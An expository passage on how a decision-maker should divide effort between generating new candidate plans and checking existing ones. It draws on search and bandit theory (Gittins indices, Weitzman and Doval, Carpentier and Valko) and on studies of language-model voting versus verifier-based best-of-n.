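One inspection is seldom enough to determine what a plan is worth. In *Searching for "Arms"* (Fershtman and Pavan, 2025), the agent learns about each option over many trials. In each period, it either tries a known option, which brings a payoff and some information, or searches for new ones. The "arms" are slot-machine levers, which mathematicians traditionally use to describe such problems.

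Each known option has an index, which Gittins and Jones introduced in 1974 for problems with a fixed set of options:

index = max over τ of E[u₀ + δu₁ + … + δ^(τ−1)u_(τ−1)] / E[1 + δ + … + δ^(τ−1)]

Here u₀, u₁, … are the payoffs from successive trials, δ is a discount factor below 1, and τ is a rule for when to drop the option. The index is the best average payoff per period the agent can expect from using the option for a while and dropping it if the results disappoint. Fershtman and Pavan define a similar index for search, which also accounts for how the agent will use what it finds. They prove that the agent does best by always choosing the action with the highest index.

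Whether an agent may need to return to old options after a search depends on whether the source of new ones is getting worse. The agent searches only when the search index is at least as high as the index of every known option, and an option's index changes only when the agent tries it. If the source is stationary or improving, the search index stays at least as high as those of the old options, so the agent never needs to return to them and each search in effect replaces the whole set. If the source deteriorates, the search index falls and an old option may again have the highest index.

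The sketches show both patterns. As long as half of new sketches are good, the agent never returns to the poor ones. If only one in twenty were good, the discovery value would drop from 7 to 4.2, and the agent would go back and inspect a poor sketch because its value, 5, would be higher.

Fershtman and Pavan also show that a better source doesn't always lead to more searching. Suppose poor sketches improve from 0 to 1. Their inspection value rises from 5 to 6, but the discovery value stays at 7, because an agent with a fallback of 7 still wouldn't inspect them. Only improvements in candidates the agent would inspect can make it search more.

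Gradual learning can also lead an agent to search for new candidates instead of inspecting old ones again. When one inspection reveals everything, an uninspected candidate is always at least as attractive as a search for another of the same kind, because the agent has already found it. When learning is gradual, a disappointing trial can make a candidate less attractive than a search for a new one.

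Suppose a city buys a service from outside firms, as in Fershtman and Pavan's application to procurement. A good firm sometimes does satisfactory work and a bad firm never does. Say that half of all firms are good, and that a good firm does satisfactory work half the time. After one failure, the probability that a firm is good falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and after two failures it falls to 1/5. The probability for an untried firm is still 1/2. If searching is cheap enough, the city should look for a new firm, even though the first may only have been unlucky.

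An earlier version of Fershtman and Pavan (2024) shows how this can make a well-meant policy backfire. In the example, a university lowers the standard that candidates from a minority group must meet for a post. If one evaluation reveals everything about a candidate, this can never reduce the group's chances of getting the post, because it makes members already in the pool more attractive as well as those not yet found. If evaluation takes several rounds, the change may help members not yet found more than a member whose first interview went badly. The committee may then widen the pool instead of interviewing that candidate again, as it would have done under the old standard, and the post may go to someone from another group.

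In Fershtman and Pavan's main model, the agent collects payoffs indefinitely and never makes a final decision, but an agent that thinks before it acts must eventually commit to one plan. Their supplement (Fershtman and Pavan, 2025) extends the index rule to some decisions of this kind. The agent must test each option a minimum number of times before it can commit to it. After that, either choosing the option must be worse than walking away, or further tests must never make the option less attractive. Many real plans would violate this condition, because a late test can reveal a flaw that makes a plan somewhat worse but still usable.

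In *Nested Search*, Zhang (2026) proves that an index rule also works when options resemble one another and inspection happens in stages. A house-hunter might learn about a neighborhood, then a street, then a particular house, and what they learn about the neighborhood applies to every house in it. The house-hunter must know in advance how these stages fit together and complete all of them before buying.

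### Choosing without inspecting

A software agent can usually carry out a plan it hasn't tested. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) studies the case where Pandora may take a box without opening it. In Doval's example, a student choosing between schools can visit a school before accepting its offer or accept it unseen. Each visit reduces the student's payoff by 0.25. School A will be worth 1, 2 or 5 to the student, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. School B will be worth 0 or 3, with equal probability.

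The reservation values are 4 for A and 2.5 for B, so if the student had to visit a school before attending it, they should visit A first. But if they can accept a place unseen, they should visit B first. If B turns out to be worth 0, they can accept A without visiting it, and if B is worth 3, they visit A and take the better school. Starting with B is worth 2.625 on average, compared with about 2.563 for starting with A and 2.5 for accepting A immediately.

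The best order also depends on the student's fallback. If they already had an offer worth 1.75, starting with A would be worth about 2.656 and starting with B would still be worth 2.625. Doval's full example has a third school, and visiting it determines how good the student's fallback is when they turn to A and B, so the student may be unable to fix the whole order in advance.

No index rule can solve this problem, even when A is the only school. The student should accept A unseen if their fallback is below 2, visit it if the fallback is between 2 and 4, and otherwise keep the fallback. An index would have to rank accepting above visiting for a fallback of 1 but below it for a fallback of 3. It can't, because an index depends only on the school and not on the fallback. Doval calls the lower threshold the backup value. She also constructs two pairs of boxes with identical reservation and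 backup values but different optimal orders, so adding a second number for each box doesn't solve the problem.

Hay and colleagues found the same difficulty in rational metareasoning, where the agent can also act without checking. Their example has three independent actions. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third has a known value. The agent can learn the value of either uncertain action, but each check reduces its utility by 0.2.

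If the third action is worth 0, the agent should start by checking the first action. This gives an expected payoff of 1.05, compared with about 1.01 for starting with the second and 1 for acting immediately. If the third action is worth 1, the agent should start with the second, which gives 1.2, compared with about 1.14 for starting with the first. An index rule would have to put the first two actions in the same order in both cases, because nothing about them has changed.

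Fershtman and Pavan explain that indexes fail in problems like these because an index is calculated for each option without reference to the others, while the best way to use one option depends on what the agent learns about another. In their example, an option yields either 100 once or 11 in every period, and the agent must choose which when it first uses the option. The better choice depends on whether another option turns out to yield 1 or 10 per period.

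Doval shows that Weitzman's simple rule remains optimal if all boxes have the same inspection cost and differ only in how spread out their rewards are around a common average. The sketch example is also unaffected, because an uninspected good sketch is worth 4 on average and continuing the search is worth 7, so the agent would never choose a sketch without inspecting it. The difficulty arises when an untested plan looks good enough to compete with further thought, as a favorite plan often does.

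### Options the agent has not thought of

Every discovery value starts from a probability distribution over candidates that the agent hasn't found. Some philosophers doubt that standard decision theory can deal with such candidates. Douven (2002), in *Decision theory and the rationality of further deliberation*, observes that Bayesian decision theory relies on the fiction that the agent is simply handed its options. It therefore leaves out features of the situation that matter a great deal in judging whether a decision was rational. For example, if a doctor chooses the better of two treatments without ever asking whether there was a third, the choice still counts as rational under the theory. Douven argues that a recognizably Bayesian theory can take these features into account.

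Ackerman, Douven and colleagues (2020), in *Satisficing, meta-reasoning, and the rationality of further deliberation*, ask when it is rational to search for further options. They want a theory that describes how people do this and explains what makes it rational. They argue that Bayesian decision theory, theories of bounded rationality and work on the secretary problem all fail to meet both requirements. In the secretary problem, candidates arrive one at a time and the agent must accept or reject each immediately. Their model combines Douven's proposal with psychological research on how people monitor their own reasoning.

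The objection is strongest if estimating the value of a discovery requires listing the possible discoveries, because an agent can't assign a probability to a plan it has never conceived of. Greminger's model doesn't require such a list, because its formula needs only a distribution over values. The scheduling program doesn't need a description of its fourth plan, only an estimate of how many minutes new plans tend to save. It still has to get that estimate from somewhere, most obviously from the plans it has already generated.

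An agent can learn about a source by using it. Suppose the agent with the sketches loses 0.5 for each computation and thinks it equally likely that half of new sketches are good or that only one in twenty is. After one poor sketch, it should put the probability of the better source at about 34%. Greminger's formula then gives a discovery value of 4.8, so the agent would go back and inspect the poor sketch. But the formula ignores that a good sketch would also be evidence that the source is the better one. If the agent takes that into account, it should draw once more and go back to inspect only if the second sketch is also poor.

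Greminger acknowledges that his formula requires that the prospects of discovery never improve. They can improve when an agent is learning about its source, because the results may be better than it expected. Fershtman and Pavan's search index covers this case because it can depend on the results of past searches, though it is harder to calculate. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, shows that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of learning rules when the agent can tell the available alternatives apart.

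People can learn from this kind of experience too. In *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*, Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues had people search many times from the same unknown distribution, and the participants' decisions about when to stop became nearly optimal. Earlier experiments with the classical version of the problem, which has no stable distribution to learn, had found no improvement.

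These results answer the objection when new candidates resemble earlier ones. Fershtman and Pavan's agent may be unsure how often each kind of option will turn up, but it knows from the start what kinds there are. A scheduling program that has generated forty variations on the evening shift can predict fairly well what a forty-first would save. It can infer very little from them about the value of a completely different approach, such as treating some patients by telephone. If nobody has thought of that approach, the program may not detect that an option is missing.

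## How the best split changes with budget and stakes

An agent can use the rules in the previous section to choose its next step, but they don't show how its total time will divide between generation and scrutiny, or how that split changes with more time or higher stakes. The effect of extra time is easiest to see with an agent that decides in advance how many candidates to generate and how many times to check each one, then chooses the candidate with the highest estimate.

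### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the agent generates n candidates whose true values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. It checks each candidate m times, and each check gives the true value plus an independent error. Let k be the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the true values. If k = 4, the errors have twice the standard deviation of the true values, so a single check reveals little.

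Averaging m checks reduces the error without removing it, and a candidate with a very high average has probably had some luck. The agent should therefore keep only a fraction m/(m + k) of each candidate's distance from the overall mean. With k = 4 and four checks, for example, a candidate that averages 10 points above the mean should get an estimate 5 points above it. After this correction the estimates are right on average, and they vary between candidates with a standard deviation of s√(m/(m + k)). The chosen candidate should therefore exceed the average candidate by

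s × M(n) × √(m/(m + k))

where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. M(n) is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so it keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The square root is the fraction of that advantage that the agent can actually capture, and it approaches 1 as the checks accumulate.

*Optimal Allocation of Finite Sampling Capacity in Accumulator Models* (Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote, 2022) derives an equivalent formula for a decision-maker who divides limited time among options that take no time to generate. Agronomists also use the fraction m/(m + k), which they call heritability, where m is the number of times they replicate each crop variety in a trial.

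The table gives the best split for k = 4 when each candidate and each check uses one unit of the budget. The last column is the expected result, in standard deviations above the average candidate.

| Budget | Candidates | Checks per candidate | Share of budget spent on checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 5.3 | 84% | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 10.6 | 91% | 2.09 |
| 10,000 | 540 | 17.5 | 95% | 2.76 |
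| 100,000 | 3,900 | 24.6 | 96% | 3.35 |

Going from a budget of 100 to 10,000 multiplies the number of candidates by 34 and the checks on each by about 3. Most of the extra budget goes to checks, because every new candidate needs its own. A larger budget therefore favors generation if one compares the number of candidates with the checks per candidate, but it favors scrutiny if one compares total computation. Even if the first check of each candidate is counted as part of generation, the share left for scrutiny rises from 68% to 89%.

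An agent that increased only generation or only checking would waste most of a larger budget. Suppose it has 10,000 units. If it generates 16 candidates and spends the rest on checking them, its result is 1.76. If it generates 5,000 candidates and checks each one once, its result is 1.64. Both are worse than the 2.09 from a well-divided budget of 1,000. The exact split matters much less, since generating 250 or 1,000 candidates instead of 540 lowers the result by less than 3%.

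When n and m are both large, the best number of checks per candidate grows roughly as k times the natural logarithm of n. Generating 1% more candidates raises M(n) by about 1/(2 ln n) percent. Making 1% more checks on each candidate uses about the same budget and raises the square root by about k/(2m) percent. The best split makes these two gains equal, which gives m ≈ k ln n. The approximation is rough at realistic sizes. For 540 candidates, it gives 25 checks each, but the right number is 17 or 18.

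Crop researchers use a simpler rule. *Estimation of the Optimal Number of Replicates in Crop Variety Trials* describes a trial as optimally replicated once heritability reaches 0.75, because further replicates bring diminishing returns. Reaching 0.75 takes 3k replicates, or 12 when k = 4, regardless of how many varieties are in the trial. In the model here, 12 checks per candidate is right for about 120 candidates, but too many for a handful and too few for thousands.

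The best split also depends on how much of the budget it takes to generate a candidate compared with checking one. If generating a candidate uses ten units instead of one, an agent with a budget of 10,000 should generate about 310 candidates and check each one about 22 times. It then uses almost a third of its budget on generation, even though it generates fewer candidates than it would at one unit each.

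When the budget is very small and the errors are so large that all the checks together reveal little, Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote find that the agent should divide its time among exactly five options, whatever the distribution of values. The square root is then close to √(m/k). With a fixed total number of checks, m is inversely proportional to n, so the agent should maximize M(n)/√n. This ratio is 0.515 for four options, 0.520 for five and 0.517 for six. People facing many alternatives often narrow them down to between two and five, and Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote suggest that this may be a good use of limited time and need not reflect a limit on attention.

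At large budgets, the best number of options depends on how their values are distributed. If the values follow a normal distribution, the number grows almost in proportion to the budget, slowed only by a logarithmic factor. If they are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote find that it grows roughly as the cube root of the budget, so a thousandfold increase in the budget calls for only about ten times as many options.

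### How rare good candidates are

The difference arises because a normal distribution has no maximum, while many real tasks have a best possible value. For example, a program can't pass more than all of its tests, and a waiting time can't fall below zero. In such tasks, it matters how often new candidates come close to the best possible value. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (Carpentier and Valko, 2015) describes this with a single number, β. The chance that a new candidate is within ε of the best possible value is roughly ε^β.

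If all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, β is 1, and one candidate in ten comes within 0.1 of the top. If β is 3, only one in a thousand does.

To end up within ε of the best possible value, the agent has to generate about 1/ε^β candidates, or it probably won't have one that good. It also needs about 1/ε² checks to tell such a candidate from slightly worse ones, because halving the error of an average takes four times as many checks. Telling good candidates apart therefore takes more computation than finding them when β is below 2, and less when β is above 2.

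With a budget of T checks, Carpentier and Valko's algorithm gets within about T^(−1/2) of the best possible value if β is below 2, and within about T^(−1/β) if β is above 2, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee a substantially better rate. Halving the gap therefore takes four times the budget if β is below 2, eight times if β is 3, and sixteen times if β is 4.

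The best number of candidates grows as T^(β/2) when β is below 2, and almost in proportion to the budget T when β is above 2. If β = 1, multiplying the budget by 100 multiplies both the best number of candidates and the average number of checks on each by ten. If β = 3, the same increase multiplies the number of candidates by nearly 100, and the average number of checks on each grows only logarithmically. So a growing budget should go increasingly to scrutiny when good candidates are plentiful, but when they are rare, the number of candidates should grow almost as fast as the budget.

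These results apply to an agent that cares only about its final choice. In *Bandits on Graphs and Structures*, Valko (2016) compares this agent with one that also receives a payoff from every trial, as in Fershtman and Pavan's main model. The second agent gives up payoff each time it tries a poor option, so it should try fewer options. The change comes at β = 1 for that agent.

The change also comes at β = 1 when checks become more reliable for candidates near the top. Suppose a perfect program passes every test. A program that fails one test in a hundred will probably fail at least once within a few hundred tests. If the tests gave noisy scores instead, detecting a shortfall of 0.01 would take about 10,000 tests. Because scrutiny needs far fewer tests in the first case, finding good candidates becomes the main difficulty sooner.

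An agent that doesn't know β can estimate it. In Carpentier and Valko's method, the agent first generates T^(1/4) candidates and checks each one T^(1/4) times, where T is the total number of checks available. If T is 10,000, the agent checks ten candidates ten times each, which uses 1% of the budget. It then estimates β from the number of candidates that score close to the best, and uses the estimate to choose its split. Carpentier and Valko prove that, for large enough budgets, this agent does only slightly worse than one that knows β from the start.

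In some tasks, the values of the options have no upper limit and aren't normally distributed. For example, a few product ideas may be far better than all the others. In work summarized in *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (2026), Eduardo Azevedo and coauthors found that a firm in this position should test many ideas on small samples instead of testing a few thoroughly. A firm doesn't need a large sample to recognize an idea that is much better than the rest.

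### Rechecking only the promising candidates

The agent in the table gives every candidate the same number of checks. Ramírez‐Ruiz and Moreno‐Bote find that this is best when the agent must assign all its checks before seeing any results. An agent that can react to results does better by rechecking only the candidates that still look good.

Carpentier and Valko's algorithm checks every candidate once and then repeatedly returns to the one with the highest optimistic estimate, which is its average score plus an allowance for uncertainty. A candidate that is 0.5 worse than the best soon drops out, while one that is only 0.05 worse may need hundreds of checks.

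A simpler method is sequential halving, which Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2023) analyze in detail in *Revisiting Simple Regret*. The agent divides its checks equally between rounds and drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. With 16 candidates and 256 checks, there are four rounds of 64 checks. Each candidate gets 4 checks in the first round, each of the 8 survivors gets 8 more, each of the next 4 gets 16, and the last 2 get 32 each. The two finalists get 60 checks each in total, compared with 16 under an even split.

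*Hyperband* (2016), a paper on choosing settings for machine-learning programs, compares the budgets needed by an even split and by halving. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an even split needs 1/ε^(2+β) checks to get within ε of the best, while halving needs the larger of 1/ε² and 1/ε^β. For β = 2 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 10,000 checks for the even split and 100 for halving. The even split needs more because it gives every candidate the thorough testing that only the finalists need.

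Selective rechecking makes scrutiny more efficient, so the agent should also generate more candidates. For β = 1, the best number of candidates grows as the cube root of the budget with an even split and as the square root with selective rechecking. If the budget grows a hundredfold, the agent should therefore generate ten times as many candidates with selective rechecking, compared with about five times as many with an even split.

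Zhao and colleagues study sets of candidates in which the gap between the best and the i-th best of n is (i/n)^α. Scores for the best 150 entries in a *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest fit this kind of pattern. For α above 1/2, which corresponds to β below 2, finding a candidate within ε of the best takes about 1/ε² checks, however many candidates there are. A larger set contains more bad candidates to reject, but it also contains proportionally more good ones, and the agent only needs to find one of them. For very large sets, they run the halving method on random subsets, so the agent doesn't have to check every candidate.

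According to *A Strategy To Exploit Surrogate Sire Technology in Livestock Breeding Programs*, most plant breeding programs first screen many individuals imprecisely, then test fewer and fewer of them with increasing precision. In the paper's livestock simulations, the best plan with enough resources to test 14,000 offspring was to test 112 candidates, with 125 offspring each. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (2026) applies similar reasoning to answers from language models, where verifiers assess different aspects of an answer and use different amounts of the budget. It recommends using the results so far to decide which answer to check next and which verifier to use.

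### When everything is worth more

Scale stakes rise when all the differences in value between options grow by the same factor while the effort of thinking stays the same. In the earlier example, a perfect check on the favorite was worth 0.40, and a new candidate from the erratic generator was worth 0.91. If we subtract 0.1 for the effort of the check and 0.8 for the effort of finding the candidate, the check is the better choice, with a net value of 0.30 against 0.11. The candidate becomes better once the stakes rise by about 40%, and at ten times the original stakes its net value is 8.3 against 3.9 for the check.

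This happens because the effort a computation takes matters less as stakes rise. At low stakes the computation that takes less effort can be better, and at high stakes the one with the larger gain is better. Sometimes that is the check, since a new candidate from the consistent generator was worth only 0.13 and the check was worth 0.40. Suppose generation takes 0.02 of effort and the check takes 0.35, in the same units as the gains. At the original stakes generation is better, with a net gain of 0.11 against 0.05. At tenfold stakes the check is better, with a net gain of 3.65 against 1.28.

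Over many computations, higher stakes have the same effect as a larger budget. Suppose each unit of computation reduces the payoff of the agent in the first table by a fixed amount, and that this makes a budget of 100 optimal. If the stakes rise tenfold, the best budget becomes about 900. The agent should then generate about 80 candidates, five times as many as before, and check each one about 10 times, twice as many as before. Over 90% of the additional computation goes to checks.

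Raising the value of each minute saved doesn't change the ratio k, because it magnifies the real differences between plans and the errors in measuring them by the same factor. If the real differences in minutes grew while the errors stayed the same, k would fall and each plan would need fewer checks.

An agent with only one candidate has to put all of its extra effort into scrutiny. In *The A/B Testing Problem with Gaussian Priors*, Azevedo, Mao and colleagues (2020) consider a firm with 1,000 business units and an idea that it expects to lower revenue by 5%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The firm can try the idea in some of its units before deciding whether to adopt it. If a trial in all 1,000 units would cost 5% of revenue, the firm should drop the idea without a trial. If that full trial would cost 1%, the firm should try the idea in 110 units, and if it would cost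 0.1%, in 430.

The first step goes from no checks to 110, because a very small trial would hardly ever change the firm's decision. The last step raises the stakes tenfold and leads to about four times as many checks. A standard statistical rule that ignores costs would require 890 units in every case. When a full trial costs 1% of revenue, following that rule would leave the firm worse off than if it dropped the idea immediately.

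All of this assumes that the agent can choose to compute for longer. Hay and colleagues note that their model can include a deadline or a fixed budget instead. In that case, multiplying every value by the same number doesn't change the best plan of work, so higher stakes of this kind don't affect the split. If every minute of waiting mattered twice as much, the scheduling program would still have only its hour and should divide it the same way.

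### When the worst outcome gets worse

Downside stakes rise when the worst outcome becomes more harmful while the possible gains stay the same. Suppose a plan yields 1 with probability 0.99 and a loss of L with probability 0.01, and doing nothing yields 0. Without a check, the plan's expected value is 0.99 − 0.01L, so the agent should carry it out if L is below 99 and refuse it if L is higher than 99.

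A perfect check lets the agent carry out the plan only when it is sound, which is worth 0.99 on average. The value of the check is therefore the smaller of 0.01L and 0.99. Below L = 99, the agent would carry out the plan even without a check, so the check is valuable because it can prevent the loss, and its value rises with L. Above L = 99, the agent would refuse the unchecked plan. The check then adds 0.99 by making the plan acceptable, however large L is.

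Real checks miss some flaws. If a check always passes sound plans but misses one flaw in ten, the agent should accept a plan that passes only if L is below 990. Two such checks that miss flaws independently would raise this limit to 9,900. The table compares their values before costs:

| Loss L | Unchecked plan | Perfect check | One imperfect check | Two imperfect checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | worth 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.099 |
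| 50 | worth 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.495 |
| 99 | worth 0 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 500 | refused | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| 2,000 | refused | 0.99 | 0 | 0.79 |

A second check adds only 0.009 when L is 10, but 0.45 when L is 500. When L is 2,000, one check alone is worth nothing, because the agent would refuse the plan even if it passed, but two checks together are worth 0.79. An agent that looks only one step ahead would therefore refuse the plan without checking it. The second check helps only because its errors are independent of the first check's. If both checks missed the same flaws, the agent would still refuse a plan that passed both whenever L was above 990.

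A second plan of the same kind is worth nothing without a check, because the agent can't tell which plan is safer. With a perfect check, the second plan adds just under 0.01, since the agent needs it only in the 1% of cases where the first plan fails. This figure doesn't depend on L.

Generating a different kind of plan can be worth much more. Suppose the agent finds a plan that certainly yields 0.8. When L is 500, the agent would otherwise do nothing, so this plan adds 0.8, while the imperfect check adds only 0.49. Once the agent has the safe plan, checking the risky one adds nothing, because the risky plan is worth only about 0.5 even if it passes. High downside stakes can therefore also be a reason to look for new options, if the agent can find safer ones.

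A safe fallback also limits how much checking a large possible loss can justify. Perfect information about the original risky plan is never worth more than 0.99. If each check reduces the payoff by 0.01, Hay and colleagues' bound implies that the agent should expect to make at most 99 checks, however large L is. Under scale stakes, the same bound rises in proportion to the stakes.

The limit depends on the agent being able to do nothing safely. Suppose it must carry out a plan, as a hospital must have a rota. If it has only one plan, even a perfect check is worth nothing, because the agent will carry out the plan whatever the result. If it has two plans of the same kind, a perfect check on the first is worth 0.0099 × (L + 1), because the agent can switch to the second if it finds a flaw. That is about 5 when L is 500 and about 20 when L is 2,000, and it keeps growing with L. The second plan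 is worth nothing without the check, so an agent in this position needs both generation and scrutiny.

The intuition that people should double-check grave decisions applies best when the stakes are possible losses, especially if they have a safe alternative and their checks can catch the flaw that would cause the loss. It is much less reliable for predicting that an agent will stop looking for new plans. Someone choosing a plan for a national power grid has reason to test the favorite again because it might cause a blackout. But small improvements to the grid are also worth a great deal, so if more computation is available, there is reason to consider more plans as well as to test them more thoroughly.

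## What language models gain from more attempts and from more checking

Researchers can separately vary how many solutions a language model generates and how much it checks them, then measure what each adds. A model picks its words partly at random, so it can attempt the same problem hundreds of times and write a different solution each time. It can also check each solution as many times as the budget allows.

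The simplest way to use repeated attempts is majority voting, also called self-consistency. The model solves the problem perhaps 100 times and gives the most common answer. The main alternative is best-of-n with a verifier, a model that scores each solution so that the highest-scoring one can be chosen. Many recent verifiers are language models that write out a step-by-step check and end with a yes-or-no verdict. The written check varies between runs, so averaging several verdicts gives a more reliable score.

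Voting combines generation with a kind of scrutiny. When the candidates are final answers, each attempt either adds a new candidate or provides more evidence for one already found. On one competition problem described below, 200 attempts by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 15 different answers, so the other 185 attempts only repeated earlier ones. But a model often makes the same mistake in many attempts, and voting then selects the resulting wrong answer.

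### Voting against written checks

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared voting and written checks at equal amounts of computation. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution takes T_S tokens and a check takes T_V, then S solutions with V checks each take 2P(T_S × S + T_V × S × V) operations. Measured in units of one solution, that is

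C = S(1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. Voting uses no checks, so its cost is simply S.

λ was 2 in most of the experiments because the checks were twice as long as the solutions. A budget of 65 therefore allows 65 unchecked solutions, 13 solutions with two checks each, 5 solutions with six checks each, or one solution with 32 checks.

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The same model wrote the solutions and, after further training, checked them. For that training, the researchers gave GPT-4o the correct solutions, had it write example checks, and kept only those that reached the right verdict. They also tested Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion, and QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length. The other test sets were AIME, a harder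 mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Earlier studies had compared voting and checking at the same number of solutions, which makes checking look efficient. With 32 checks per solution, the 8-billion-parameter Llama matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But each solution and its checks took 65 units of compute instead of one, so the total was about 16 times as large. Even when Singhi and colleagues allowed other numbers of checks, checking needed up to 8 times as much compute to match voting. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and checking did better only with much more compute than that.

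| Model and test | Compute needed to match voting | Best gain over voting | Compute needed for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Llama 8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double | 256 times |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

The order is the same in every row, but some of the gains come from very few problems. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a 3.8% gain is at most about five problems. On GPQA Diamond, the 70-billion-parameter model gained 2.5% over voting with 256 times the compute, which is fewer than two of the 64 questions.

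These models are also small by present standards, and the multiples would probably differ for stronger ones. The quality of the checks mattered a great deal, since the verifier with further training reached a given accuracy with up to 16 times less compute than the same model without that training. Singhi and colleagues expect checking to become more efficient as models get better at it, and QwQ-32B, the one reasoning model they tried, needed the least extra compute to benefit from it.

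They also measured how best to divide a growing compute budget, C, between solutions and checks. With the smaller Llama on MATH, they tried up to 128 solutions and up to 128 checks on each, and found the best combination at each budget. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. With a hundred times as much compute, it is therefore best to generate about 14 times as many solutions and run about 6 times as many checks on each.

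As in the theoretical split, most of the compute goes to checks, since with λ = 2 even four checks per solution take eight ninths of the budget. The numbers of solutions and checks grow more evenly here than in the earlier example with normally distributed values. That makes sense for problems with a correct answer, because once the model has found it, further solutions can't be better.

### Finding one right answer among 200

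In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) found much larger gains from checking. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each one up to 50 times. In each check, the model first rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. When the leading solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

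| Method | AIME 2024 (15 problems) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Voting, 200 attempts | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Voting, 1,000 attempts | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Checking, 200 attempts | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 solutions gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. Voting would have chosen 1. The checks gave 601 a score of 98%, compared with 76% for the highest-scoring wrong answer and 36% for 1.

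These results agree with those of Singhi and colleagues once we account for the budget. Even if a check took no more tokens than a solution, 200 solutions with 50 checks each would use as much compute as 10,200 unchecked solutions. On AIME, voting was no more accurate with 10,000 solutions than with 50. Zhao and colleagues therefore used far more compute than voting could benefit from. The smaller models also began to benefit from checks once voting stopped improving. At the prices of the time, the full procedure cost about $650 per question. Dropping weak solutions after ten checks reduced this to about $200, and using a cheaper model as the verifier reduced it to $12.

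Checking also helps more when the problems are harder. On MATH, where voting already solved 92% of the problems, checking solved 7 more out of 500, while on AIME it doubled the number solved. Singhi and colleagues found that checks improved accuracy by up to 30% over voting on the hardest level of MATH. The most common answer to a hard problem is often wrong, so a verifier has more mistakes to correct.

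However, the verifier has to be good enough to do so. Without the comparisons between leading solutions, Gemini would have solved 457 of the MATH problems, slightly fewer than by voting. Zhao and colleagues also collected pairs of right and wrong solutions that were hard to tell apart and tested other models on them with a simple prompt. GPT-4o identified 31% of the wrong solutions, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, identified 69%. Random guessing would have identified 20%.

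The potential gains from better generation and better checking varied by task. Of the 15 AIME problems, 11 had at least one correct solution among the 200, and the checks selected a correct one for 8. The model therefore missed four problems because it never produced a correct solution, and three because the checks didn't select one. On a set of 45 spatial puzzles, the model found the right answer to 43 but chose it for only 21. More attempts could have added at most two correct answers, while better checking could have added 22.

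Generating more solutions also made the checks more accurate, which Zhao and colleagues call implicit scaling. Among problems with at least one correct solution, the verifier's accuracy rose with the number of attempts, although one would expect more mistakes with more solutions to choose between. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly and rigorously written, which the verifier recognizes more easily. A larger pool may also contain more persuasive wrong solutions, so the effect depends on the verifier favoring correct, rigorous solutions over persuasive wrong ones.

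### Starting afresh or improving an old attempt

Neither of the methods described so far uses the results of one attempt to write the next. In programming, an agent can run a program against tests, see which ones fail, and then either fix the program or start again. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) introduces adaptive branching tree search, a method that makes this choice at every step.

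The method keeps a probability distribution for the score it would get from each option, which is either a fresh attempt or a further revision of any earlier one. It draws a random score from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw. It often chooses options that have scored well or that have little data. For a fresh attempt, it estimates the distribution from how much earlier attempts varied in quality, which is the same information an agent needs to estimate the value of discovering a new option.

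Both options are forms of generation, like repairing plan B in the hospital. Running the tests is the scrutiny, and the results determine where the next candidate comes from.

Misaki and colleagues compared this adaptive method with repeated sampling, which always starts afresh, and with a standard tree search that writes five versions at each step. They allowed up to 128 calls to GPT-4o and 512 to DeepSeek-V3 on a set of programming-contest problems. Only the public tests were available during the search, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the hidden ones. With GPT-4o, one variant of the adaptive method beat both alternatives at every budget reported. With DeepSeek-V3, all the methods did about equally well up to 64 calls, after which two of the three adaptive variants did clearly better than the rest.

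The results were less consistent in three machine-learning competitions. Adaptive search beat repeated sampling in two of them. In the third, one version of adaptive search did better than repeated sampling and another did slightly worse. Misaki and colleagues note that the method depends on a reliable evaluator, which can be hard to build.

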